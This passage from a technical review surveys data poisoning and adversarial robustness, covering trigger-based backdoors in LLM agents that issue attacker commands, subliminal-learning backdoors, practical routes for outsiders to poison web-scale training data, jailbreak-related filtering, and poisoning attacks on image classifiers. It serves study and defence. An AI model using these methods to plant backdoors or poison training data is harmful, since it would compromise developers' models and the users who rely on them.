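Hu and colleagues tested agents after poisoning 0.1% of the training corpus, or about 500,000 documents for the largest model. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt. When the trigger was text that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of prompts and in about half of all attempts. When the trigger was a rare string, it did so at least once on only 10.5% of prompts.

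At lower doses, neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training data predicted the results. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the attack worked on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These figures also come from single runs, and much of the difference may be noise, since results varied several-fold across repeated runs at the 0.1% share.

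Two studies of fine-tuning disagree about whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, found that the number determined whether a backdoor took hold in a 4-billion-parameter agent, and that none did with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that the share determined the success of an attack that gives a model a favourable attitude towards a chosen person or thing. According to *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post about the same work, 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones were as effective as 4,000 with 6,000. One possible reason for the disagreement is that the basic version of this attack has no trigger, so the clean examples directly counteract what the poisoned ones teach. Clean data does little to counteract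 a backdoor with a rare trigger, because the trigger never appears in that data.

### When clean data makes the poison work

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German words. A model trained on such data can still pick up a trait from the model that produced it if both started from the same weights. This is called subliminal learning.

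A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on both sets answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so longer training could not explain the result. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

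In a fixed-size training set with 30,000 lists, the rate was zero when all the lists were clean, 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and zero again when all were poisoned. A developer who tested the poisoned lists separately would have concluded they were harmless.

The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small MNIST network on 500 digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label "7", along with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The network misread 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

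They argue that the poisoned examples leave the cause of the trait ambiguous. Every poisoned list contains both the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (the name), so a model could associate German with either. Training tends to link German to the task, because the task takes up much more of each example than the name. That association does not affect ordinary questions, which do not involve lists of numbers. In clean lists, the task occurs without the trait, which makes the trigger the better explanation.

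Clarke and colleagues express this as a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that appears when an ordinary question contains the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones. The constant a represents training's resistance to associating the trait with the task, and c, which is much larger, represents its resistance to associating the trait with the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. Adding 10,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises L to 0.69, and adding 100,000 instead raises it to 0.76. With 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is still 0.03.

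The formula fits the general pattern but does not explain some results. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, learned to answer Michael in German when trained on 50,000 or more poisoned lists and no clean ones. The effect also disappeared when Clarke and colleagues used a simpler training algorithm. Apart from the MNIST network, they tested only two small language models, mostly by training a small set of added weights. They did not test pretraining.

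This result is compatible with a near-constant count of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B still needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor. A pretraining corpus also contains plenty of text without the trigger, so the models in the 2025 study probably always had the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add. Clean data can still weaken an attack when poisoned examples are extremely sparse. In the German test, the rate fell again once batches, the groups of examples used for each training update, averaged fewer than one poisoned example.

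One of their experiments concerns a safety technique in which developers train a model on examples of cheating, together with a prompt that asks for cheating, in the hope that it will behave well without that prompt. Qwen3-8B trained only on such examples gave misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers to 6.7% of test questions under that prompt. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%, but it stayed at 4.5% under an ordinary prompt. A developer who tested only with ordinary prompts would have missed the increase.

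### Getting poison into web-scale data

The researchers in these experiments poisoned the training data themselves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could do the same. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and some addresses are on expired domains, which an attacker could buy to replace the images. They calculated that $60 would buy enough of these domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. In a simulation, replacing 1,000 images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

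They also found that an attacker could predict when Wikipedia would copy each article into its regular public snapshots. A malicious edit made just before an article is copied would stay in the snapshot even if editors removed it from the site minutes later. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from this work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in this way.

Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used the expired-domain attack. After they warned the maintainers of ten datasets, six adopted checks that compare each downloaded file with a digital fingerprint of the original. But three datasets released later did not include such fingerprints.

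Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, so Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comments on ordinary websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In simulations, 71.9% of comments on such pages survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed Dolma 3's filters. Multiplying the three gives

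0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13% of pages. At that rate, placing 250 poisoned documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. Text in advertisements, by contrast, did not reach the training data at all.

The estimate is uncertain because it relies on one set of filters and on simulated comments. Real websites may block automated posting, and AI companies may filter their data differently. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could remove comments before training or treat pages with open comment forms as less trustworthy.

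Some people are now openly trying to poison training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines public tools that serve damaging text to web crawlers, including Poison Fountain, which dates from December 2025. Supporters and critics disagree on whether the tools work. In the forum threads the paper analyses, 11 people claim that the text passes training-data filters, and 16 expect the filters to remove it.

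### Whether later training removes the effect

The further training that developers give a pretrained model before release may weaken a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises the 2024 study in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. Three of the four attacks, including the gibberish backdoor, still had a measurable effect after further training. The fourth, which was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, was less persistent.

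In several other tests, later training removed most or all of the effect. Souly and colleagues found that enough clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate of their Llama backdoor almost to zero. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples of German questions answered in English reduced the success rate to below 30%. This test favours the defender, because the examples directly opposed the hidden behaviour, which a real developer would not know about. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated a backdoor from an earlier stage of fine-tuning.

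The agents that Hu and colleagues trained are an important counterexample. With 0.1% poison and the natural trigger, the largest agent's backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning that rewarded task completion. None of this later training involved the trigger, so it put little pressure on the model to unlearn the behaviour. The poisoned agents also performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

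Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept the backdoor better, but Graf and colleagues found the opposite for a different kind of poison. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor. When the poison made up 0.1% of the training data, it raised the smallest model's preference for the favoured company by 18.6 percentage points before instruction tuning and 7.4 points after it. For the largest model, the increase fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. This poison had no trigger, so later training may have affected it more directly. All the models in both studies were far smaller than current commercial models, so it is risky to extrapolate either trend to them.

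### Filtering and adversarial prompts

Filtering can remove some poisoned documents before training, but it works better on text that looks odd. Graf and colleagues tested a common processing step in which another language model rewrites web pages. The rewriting removed gibberish and similar attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false or biased claims. The number lists in the German experiment would be even harder to filter by content, since nothing in them looks wrong.

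Developers also filter out harmful text that nobody planted, and this can affect how well a model resists adversarial prompts, often called jailbreaks. A jailbreak is the language-model equivalent of an evasion attack. The attacker words a request so that a trained model gives an answer it would normally refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering pretraining data can help build durable safeguards around knowledge related to biological threats. A likely reason is that a prompt cannot easily extract information the model never learned.

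Toxic language, by contrast, requires no specialised knowledge to produce. *Deep Ignorance* cites earlier research in which filtering out toxic text made models more vulnerable to some adversarial prompts. Its own test used 250 harmful requests and two models with 1.7 billion parameters each, one of them trained on data from which toxic and harmful text had been removed. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful output, was effective. The filtering results supported the paper's hypothesis that filtering has basic limits when a harmful behaviour requires no precise information.

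This may be partly because more toxic text in pretraining can make toxicity less entangled with a model's other features, a finding that Clarke and colleagues mention. Later safety training might then suppress toxicity more cleanly. A model trained on very little toxic text may not represent toxicity distinctly enough for safety training to target it.

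## Wrong labels and planted examples that lower robustness but not accuracy

A developer who checks only clean accuracy can miss a weakness that came from the training data, such as a backdoor. Training data can also make a model easier to fool with ordinary adversarial examples, which need no trigger, while hardly changing its clean accuracy. Either an attacker or random labelling mistakes can cause this.

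### Networks that fit wrong labels

Large neural networks often fit every example in their training set, including the mislabelled ones. Many still do well on new inputs, although classical statistics suggests they should do badly. Researchers call this benign overfitting. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all the theoretical results for neural networks assume that each input has many more values than there are training examples. CIFAR-10 doesn't meet that assumption because it has far more training pictures than values per picture.

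In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) tested whether overfitting that doesn't hurt test accuracy makes a model more vulnerable to attack. They took one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1, made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to copies of them, and flipped some of the labels. They then trained a small network and attacked it with 400 steps of projected gradient descent at an L-infinity budget of 64/255. With a noise variance of 1, the error on clean test images stayed close to zero over a range of flip rates, while the error under attack rose steeply.

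With very faint noise, the training images in each class were nearly identical. The network could not distinguish the mislabelled ones, so it did not fit them, and its error stayed low with and without an attack. This suggests that wrong labels are harmful mainly when the network fits them.

Sanyal and colleagues found the same pattern on the full MNIST dataset when they gave random labels to a varying share of the training images. As the share grew, robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy. *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) gives approximate values read from their curves for a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10. At 10% label noise, an attack with a budget of 0.004, or about 1/255, reduced robust accuracy to 20%. At 70% noise, a quarter of that budget had the same effect. Both budgets are far below the usual 8/255, at which an undefended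 network normally fails with or without label noise.

The toy experiment also suggested a mechanism. In the network's internal features, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images. For instance, a 0 that the attack made the network classify as a 1 lay near training 0s labelled "1". After 20 training steps, the network classified the correctly labelled images well but had not yet fitted the wrong labels, and it was hard to attack. By step 160, it had fitted the wrong labels too and was much more vulnerable.

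### The covering argument

A few wrong labels can make a model vulnerable on many inputs. Suppose the possible inputs are divided into regions small enough that an attacker's budget allows a move from any point in a region to any other. If one training example in a region has a wrong label and the model fits it, the attacker can move every other input in that region to that example's position, where the model gives the wrong answer. The model may be right everywhere else in the region, so its clean accuracy can stay close to perfect.

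Suppose an input falls in a given region with probability p, and each label is wrong with probability η. The chance that m training examples put at least one wrong label in the region is

1 − (1 − pη)^m

For p = 0.001 and η = 5%, this is about 22% with 5,000 training examples and 92% with 50,000. If 1,000 such regions cover all the inputs, an attacker could on average reach an error from 22% of inputs with the smaller training set and 92% with the larger one. More data makes the problem worse here because a fixed noise rate produces more wrong labels.

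Sanyal and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind. For 1,000 equally likely regions and 5% noise, it takes about 198,000 examples to be 95% sure that every region contains a wrong label. They had to assume that each region contains inputs of only one class and that no region is much less likely than the others. Paleka and Sanyal doubted that real datasets are so tidy and removed both assumptions. In their theorem, N is the number of regions of radius ρ/2 needed to cover some chosen set of inputs, and μ is the probability that an input belongs to that set. If

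m ≥ (8N / μη) · ln(2N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, an attacker with budget ρ can fool any classifier that fits all the training labels on at least a share μ/4 of inputs. The guarantee covers only a quarter of the chosen set because the proof leaves out regions with too little probability and counts the damage to one class at a time. The greater generality also requires more data. With the same 1,000 regions, 5% noise and 95% confidence, the formula asks for about 1.7 million examples.

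For real images, the number of regions is enormous. A region with an L-infinity radius of 0.1 is a cube 0.2 wide, so covering every possible MNIST image takes 5^784 cubes, a number with more than 500 digits. Paleka and Sanyal roughly estimate that even more examples are needed, 10^784. Yet the effect appears in experiments with about 50,000 images.

The theorem cannot explain the strength of the effect, even if we take into account that real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. If they lay on a surface with k dimensions, N would grow as (1/ρ)^k, and the same damage at a quarter of the budget would need 4^k times as much noise. In the CIFAR-10 curves it needed seven times as much, which gives k ≈ 1.4, but photographs of animals and vehicles surely vary in more than two ways.

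It also cannot be improved much without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal constructed a case in which inputs lie on a high-dimensional sphere and the training examples are so far apart that a classifier can fit every wrong label and still resist attack on almost all inputs. This remains possible even when the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension.

The missing part of the explanation is probably how networks fit a wrong label. A network's output usually changes smoothly, so fitting a mislabelled example is likely to change its answers in the surrounding area too, although a classifier could in principle be wrong only at that exact point. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data that lies on a line in a plane. Their classifier fits each wrong label with a T-shaped patch, whose narrow stem touches the line only at the mislabelled example and whose wide bar lies just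 above a long stretch of the line. Clean inputs on that stretch are classified correctly, but a small upward shift moves any of them into the bar. They conjecture that simple neural networks behave similarly, which would greatly reduce the number of examples needed.

### When the model does not fit every label

The covering argument fails if the model doesn't fit the wrong labels, because the attacker then has no error to move towards. Stopping training early can prevent the model from fitting them, since networks tend to fit wrong labels last. Adversarial training can also prevent this, because fitting a mislabelled example would require the network to give the wrong answer for every perturbation of that example within the budget, which conflicts with any correctly labelled examples nearby.

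Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images. A normally trained network fitted every training label. An adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of them from the randomised group, so it fitted almost every label that had been left alone. About a tenth of the 9,000 random labels would be right by chance, which leaves roughly 8,100 wrong labels, and the network apparently still fitted about seven in eight of these.

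Adversarial training also fails to fit some correctly labelled images, such as an unusual cat that resembles no other cat in the training set. For the network, fitting such an image is much like fitting a mislabelled one. If the test set contains a similar cat, the adversarially trained network tends to misclassify it too, which may explain part of the usual loss of accuracy on clean images. For ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean test images was 95.25% after normal training, 92.77% after adversarial training with an L2 budget of 0.25, and 81.62% with a budget of 1. Accuracy on the clean training images also fell, from 99.98% to 97.23% and 86.03%.

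Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove that exact fitting has a cost in a different setting, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. Each training value is the true value plus random noise ξ, and the model has to come within δ of every training value. Their lower limit on the error under attack contains a term that other models can avoid:

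average over inputs of the expected maximum of (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊²

The maximum is taken over all training examples within the attacker's reach, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. If the model must fit the data exactly, δ is 0, and the attacker can pick the training example with the most extreme noise. With normally distributed noise, the largest of ten errors is typically about 1.9 standard deviations, and the largest of a thousand is about 3.4. More training data therefore makes an exactly fitted model less robust, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. If the fit is loose enough, the extra term becomes negligible and the model can be as robust as any other, up to a constant factor. Simulations and a test on real data support these results, but the results concern regression and do not carry over directly to classifiers.

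### Random, chosen and human mistakes

An attacker who can choose which labels are wrong should do more damage than chance. The label flips designed against support vector machines did so when the aim was to lower accuracy. Paleka and Sanyal ask how much choice helps when the aim is to lower robustness. Their attacker adds mislabelled examples wherever they do most harm, and they compare the result with random errors at the same rate. They show that

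R_random(2ρ) ≥ ½ · R_chosen(ρ)

where R is the share of inputs that an attacker is guaranteed to be able to fool within the stated budget, whichever label-fitting classifier the developer ends up with. The random errors need twice the perturbation budget and a training set larger by a factor of about log m. The attacker needs only one wrong label per region, but random errors fall repeatedly in some regions and miss others, just as someone who buys random packets of football cards gets many duplicates before completing the set.

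Paleka and Sanyal conclude that random noise is almost as harmful as the worst poisoning. This is a fair description of how the two scale, but their comparison gives the random case more examples and more wrong labels, both by a logarithmic factor. For 50,000 examples that factor is about 11, so the random case gets more than half a million examples and about eleven times as many wrong labels. At equal size, an attacker's choices could still matter a great deal.

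Paleka and Sanyal found that human labelling errors reduce robustness less than random errors do. They trained ResNet-34 networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 labelled by majority vote among three annotators. About 9% of these labels were wrong on CIFAR-10 and about 40% on CIFAR-100. For comparison, they trained networks on the original labels and on labels with random errors at the same rates. They trained every network until it fitted all its labels. Random errors reduced robustness more on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 the network trained on human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

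The likely reason is that people mislabel unusual pictures, which have few neighbours. Suppose half of all inputs fall in 10 common regions and the other half in 1,000 rare ones, and a training set of 1,000 examples has about 50 wrong labels. If the errors are random, about 47% of inputs share a region with a wrongly labelled example. If the errors affect only rare inputs, only 2.4% do, because few other inputs fall in the same region as each error. Consistent with this, the CIFAR-10 pictures that annotators mislabelled had higher than average memorisation scores, which measure how much worse a network does on a picture when that picture is missing from its training set.

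Experiments with random label noise therefore probably overstate the danger of ordinary annotation errors. They may be a better guide to errors unrelated to the image, such as a software fault that shuffles some labels.

### Why correct labels are not enough

Even standard datasets contain wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues found several in MNIST and CIFAR-10 by manually inspecting the training images that adversarially trained networks had misclassified. They show examples but do not estimate the total. Normally trained networks had fitted the wrong label in every example shown.

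Correcting these labels would not make the networks robust. Sanyal and colleagues found that networks trained on synthetic data without wrong labels were also far more vulnerable than necessary, because normal training tends to produce boundaries that are too simple. In one of their examples, the inputs are points on a plane, grouped in round clusters. One class has clusters centred at (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on, and the other at (2, 1), (3, 2), (4, 3) and so on. A straight diagonal line separates the classes but passes about 0.35 from every centre, while a staircase-shaped boundary stays 0.5 away. If the clusters have a radius of 0.3, the straight line comes within 0.05 of them, and the staircase stays 0.2 away. Both boundaries classify every clean input correctly, so a developer who looked only at clean accuracy would have no reason to prefer the staircase.

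More detailed labels can push a network towards a more robust decision boundary. CIFAR-100 has 100 narrow classes, which form 20 broad groups. Sanyal and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on the broad labels and another on the same images with the narrow labels. They then added up the second network's outputs within each group so that both networks predicted the broad groups. The network trained on narrow labels made fewer errors under attack at every perturbation budget they tried.

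### Deferred poisoning

Sanyal and colleagues warned that an attacker could insert label noise to make a model vulnerable without hurting its test accuracy. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes a method with the same aim that keeps the labels correct and slightly alters the images. The poisoned network is meant to behave normally when the developer tests it but fail when someone later attacks it.

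They do this by sharpening the loss surface around the training pictures. If a network fits a picture x well, the loss there is low and nearly flat, and a small change h raises it by about

½ hᵀHh

where H is the Hessian, as in influence functions, but with respect to the pixels instead of the network's parameters. In one dimension, a change of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01 if the curvature is 2, and by 1 if it is 200. The loss at x itself can be equally low in both cases, so clean accuracy need not reveal the difference.

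The attacker alternates between two steps on a network of their own. One trains the network to classify both the original and the altered pictures correctly. The other adjusts the alterations to minimise

loss on the altered picture − Q

where Q is the sum of the squared entries of H, so the alterations move towards points where the network is still right but the loss curves sharply. Computing H takes about eight seconds for one CIFAR-10 picture. He and colleagues therefore replace Q with a quantity that measures curvature in one direction at a time, which takes 0.008 seconds. Altering all of CIFAR-10 then takes about four hours.

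The attacker needs access to the training set but not to the developer's network. He and colleagues used a VGG16 network to make the alterations, limited them to 3/255, and trained several other network designs on the altered data. To measure robustness, they found the smallest change to each picture that fools the network, expressed its size as a percentage of the picture's size, and averaged the results. The table gives each value for the original data and then for the poisoned data.

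| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Fast gradient sign method | Projected gradient descent | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 74% → 73% | 0.75 → 0.58 | 0.48 → 0.42 | 0.24 → 0.08 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 72% → 72% | 0.74 → 0.48 | 0.50 → 0.42 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | 73% → 72% | 0.82 → 0.50 | 0.49 → 0.43 | 0.23 → 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 89% → 75% | 1.86 → 0.58 | 0.94 → 0.50 | 1.19 → 0.32 |
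| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81% → 76% | 1.62 → 0.79 | 1.01 → 0.57 | 1.24 → 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 78% → 73% | 2.84 → 1.38 | 1.48 → 0.62 | 1.21 → 0.45 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 95% → 88% | 3.83 → 1.54 | 1.98 → 0.93 | 5.39 → 1.10 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94% → 89% | 3.33 → 1.78 | 1.73 → 1.03 | 2.57 → 1.24 |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 92% → 88% | 3.24 → 1.63 | 1.59 → 0.97 | 2.48 → 1.16 |

He and colleagues describe the clean accuracy as almost unchanged, but this is true only of TinyImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by 4 to 7 points on SVHN and by as much as 14 on CIFAR-10, drops that a developer who knew what these networks normally achieve would notice. On TinyImageNet, where the attack was well hidden, the change needed to fool the network fell by about two-thirds when measured with DeepFool, but by about an eighth to a sixth when measured with projected gradient descent.

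Poisoning only part of the data hides the attack better. With 40% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, VGG16 lost just two percentage points of clean accuracy, while the change DeepFool needed to fool it fell from 1.19% to 0.73%. With 20% poisoned, the results were mixed, and the network became more resistant to the fast gradient sign method. An attacker therefore seems to need control of a large part of the training set, which limits the threat to cases such as a dataset from a single dishonest supplier.

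The poisoned networks were also sensitive to random noise. Gaussian noise reduced the accuracy of VGG16 on CIFAR-10 from 89% to 80% after training on the original data, but from 75% to 45% after training on the poisoned data. This makes the attack more harmful, since fog or poor light might cause errors even if nobody tampers with the images. The developer can also test for this sensitivity quickly, because adding noise to a few hundred test pictures takes seconds.

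Common defences did little. Blanking out parts of the training pictures, converting them to greyscale and compressing them as JPEG files all left VGG16 far less robust than a network trained on the original data. Sharpness-aware minimisation also had almost no effect. This training method flattens the loss surface with respect to the parameters, while the attack sharpens it with respect to the pixels. Adversarial training helped more, raising the DeepFool figure for VGG16 from 0.32% to 0.94%. He and colleagues got the best results by penalising curvature with respect to the pixels during training. This raised the figure to 1.52%, above the 1.19% of the undefended network trained on clean data, with a clean accuracy of 80%. On the two ResNets, however, the same defence reduced clean accuracy by a further five points or so beyond the loss caused by the poison.

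Sharp curvature is not a reliable sign of poisoning in general. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) analyses a simpler attack, in which the attacker plants many copies of a mislabelled pattern. The paper identifies conditions under which the poison works well while the loss stays fairly flat around the input. Adversarial training weakens this attack too, but reduces the model's performance somewhat.

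### Poisoning adversarial training

Adversarial training restored most of the clean accuracy that Fowl and colleagues' poison had destroyed. But developers use adversarial training mainly to make networks robust, and Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, asked whether it still does so when the training data is poisoned.

Tao and colleagues found that the direction of the alteration matters. Fowl and colleagues had pushed each picture towards a wrong class, while Tao and colleagues pushed it towards its own class, which makes it easier to classify. They call this a hypocritical perturbation because it looks helpful but does harm.

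In a simple model of this effect, each input has one strong feature, which averages +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, and 300 weak features, which average only +0.1 and −0.1. Every feature has a standard deviation of 1/3 within each class. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can move the weak features' averages from +0.1 to −0.1, or the reverse, so that they point to the wrong class. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.2 therefore produces a classifier that uses only the strong feature and has a robust accuracy of about 99%.

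Suppose the poisoner adds 0.2 to every feature of the positive training examples and subtracts 0.2 from every feature of the negative examples. The weak features then average 0.3 in the positive class, and the simulated attack during training lowers them only to 0.1. They still indicate the right class, so the classifier learns to rely on them. In real inputs they average 0.1 as before, and an attacker can make all 300 indicate the wrong class at once. The classifier's robust accuracy is below 1%.

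In this model, the developer can undo the damage by training with a budget of 0.3, which is enough to cancel the strengthened features. For any dataset, a training budget of twice the poisoner's is sufficient. If the poisoner moves a picture by at most ε, every point within ε of the original lies within 2ε of the altered version, so the training covers every attack of size up to ε on the original. Tao and colleagues recommend about 1.5 to 1.75 times ε in practice, because larger budgets reduce clean accuracy.

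In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) tested two ways of altering all of CIFAR-10, a dataset of real pictures. Robust error-minimising noise, an earlier method by Fu and colleagues, changes pixel values by up to 8/255 so that pictures stay easy to classify even under attack. Zhang and colleagues' own method adds a visible sticker that covers 3% of each picture. The table shows the results for networks trained and attacked at the same budget.

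| Budget | Original data, clean / robust accuracy | Error-minimising noise, clean / robust accuracy | Stickers, clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.8% / 67.2% | 51.4% / 31.9% | 70.3% / 50.6% |
| 8/255 | 81.5% / 50.5% | 83.7% / 37.9% | 63.7% / 38.4% |
| 12/255 | 72.3% / 40.0% | 74.1% / 37.0% | 66.0% / 36.6% |
| 16/255 | 62.0% / 32.7% | 63.6% / 31.8% | 60.4% / 32.0% |

At the standard budget of 8/255, the noise raised clean accuracy by about two points and lowered robust accuracy by more than twelve. A developer who looked only at clean accuracy would think the altered data was slightly better. Zhang and colleagues count the higher clean accuracy as a failure because they want to discourage people from training on pictures taken without permission, but it is close to ideal for an attacker who wants to hide a weakness. Each accuracy is the best the network reached at any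 point in training, so the two may come from different versions of the network.

The damage almost disappears at 16/255, twice the poisoner's budget, as Tao and colleagues' theorem suggests, but clean accuracy drops to about 64%. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the noise lowered robust accuracy by only 1.4 points, so the strong result on CIFAR-10 may not be typical.

*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that poisoning CIFAR-100 with larger hypocritical perturbations led to lower robust accuracy. The test images also came from the poisoned distribution, so the result does not directly show how well the networks would withstand attacks on clean images.

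Some poisons leave both clean and robust accuracy intact. Zhang and colleagues altered 4% of CIFAR-10 images by up to 16/255 to make an adversarially trained network misclassify one chosen picture. They adapted Witches' Brew by crafting the poison on an adversarially trained surrogate. Their version succeeded in 62.5% of trials against a ResNet-18, while the original never did. Neither version worked on the unaltered target picture when the developer used a VGG-11. The developer in these tests trained with a budget of only 2/255, far below the usual one.

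With the same poisoned dataset, the attack never succeeded after 40 passes through the data, but it succeeded in 62.5% of trials after 60 passes and in every trial after 80. In the longer runs, the network's robust accuracy on test pictures had begun to fall while it continued to fit the training set, a pattern called robust overfitting. Stopping training earlier limits the harm, as it does with wrong labels.

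Poisoning can weaken a certified defence, which proves that no change within some radius of an input can alter the model's answer. The proof still holds because it concerns the trained model, but the radius can shrink. For a linear classifier, the largest certifiable radius is the input's distance to the decision boundary. In the linear example at the start, a few wrong labels cut that distance by more than half without changing the model's answer. Poisoning can also make the answer wrong, and a certificate then guarantees that no change within the radius will correct it.

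### Changing the weights instead of the data

Someone who can edit the trained model does not need to poison its data. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, make a linear classifier vulnerable by replacing its weights w with

w′ = w + k·u

where u is a direction in which real inputs do not vary. Suppose the second of two input values is always 0, w is (1, 0) and u is (0, 1). With k = 10, the new weights are (1, 10). Every real input gets exactly the same score as before, so accuracy cannot change. But an input with a score of 1 was at distance 1 from the boundary and is now at distance 1/√101, or about 0.1. Increasing k reduces the distance further, without limit.

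MNIST has directions in which its pictures never vary, because the pixels near the edges are always black. Tanay and colleagues tilted a classifier of 3s and 7s by increasing amounts, and its error rate stayed at 2.0% while the changes needed to fool it shrank. Other datasets have no such directions, but they have many in which pictures barely vary. Tanay and colleagues used 32 of these to alter the first layer of a network trained on SVHN. Its accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median L2 change needed to fool it fell 22-fold, from 1.5 to 0.067. None of the deferred poisoning results combines such a large loss of robustness with unchanged accuracy.

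Poisoning creates the same kind of weakness less directly, because the attacker relies on training to produce the harmful weights. But it can work where editing the weights directly is awkward. The early layers of modern image networks, for example, process only a few pixels at a time, which leaves little room to tilt those layers. To poison such a network, Tanay and colleagues built a faint pattern from directions in which CIFAR-10 pictures hardly vary, added it to some training pictures, and gave those pictures a label of the attacker's choice.

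With half the training data altered, the networks averaged 94.9% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for one trained on clean data, and adding the pattern to test pictures reliably fooled them. The attack still worked when only 0.1% of the training data contained the pattern, but became much weaker at 0.01%. Deferred poisoning needed around 40% of the same dataset, probably because it has to make the network sensitive in a general way that anyone can exploit, while the pattern attack only has to teach it one faint signal that only the attacker knows.

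## Class balance and image source

Most real training sets contain more examples of some classes than of others, and two developers who collect photographs for the same task rarely get them from the same source. These differences can change the outcome of an evasion attack by making the target easier to fool, whoever attacks it, or by making the attacker's surrogate a better or worse stand-in for the target.

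Inkawhich (2021) points out in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target* that researchers usually train the surrogate and the target on the same benchmark, which has probably made transfer look easier than it is. The 2013 test with two halves of MNIST suggests the same.

### The DUMB study

Alecci, Conti and colleagues tried to attack commercial models but did not know what data to train a surrogate on. They then designed the experiment in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), which varied the training data directly. "DUMB" stands for dataset sources, model architecture and balance.

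They chose three tasks with two classes each: bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, and men or women. For each task, they collected one dataset through Bing and another through Google, each with about 14,000 images. They deleted duplicates, manually removed sketches and other unsuitable pictures, and kept 5,000 pictures per class, 3,500 of them for training. To unbalance the classes, they kept all 3,500 training pictures of one class and randomly cut the other to 2,334, 1,500 or 875, which gives ratios of 40/60, 30/70 and 20/80. Bicycles, cats and men were always the minority. The test sets stayed balanced.

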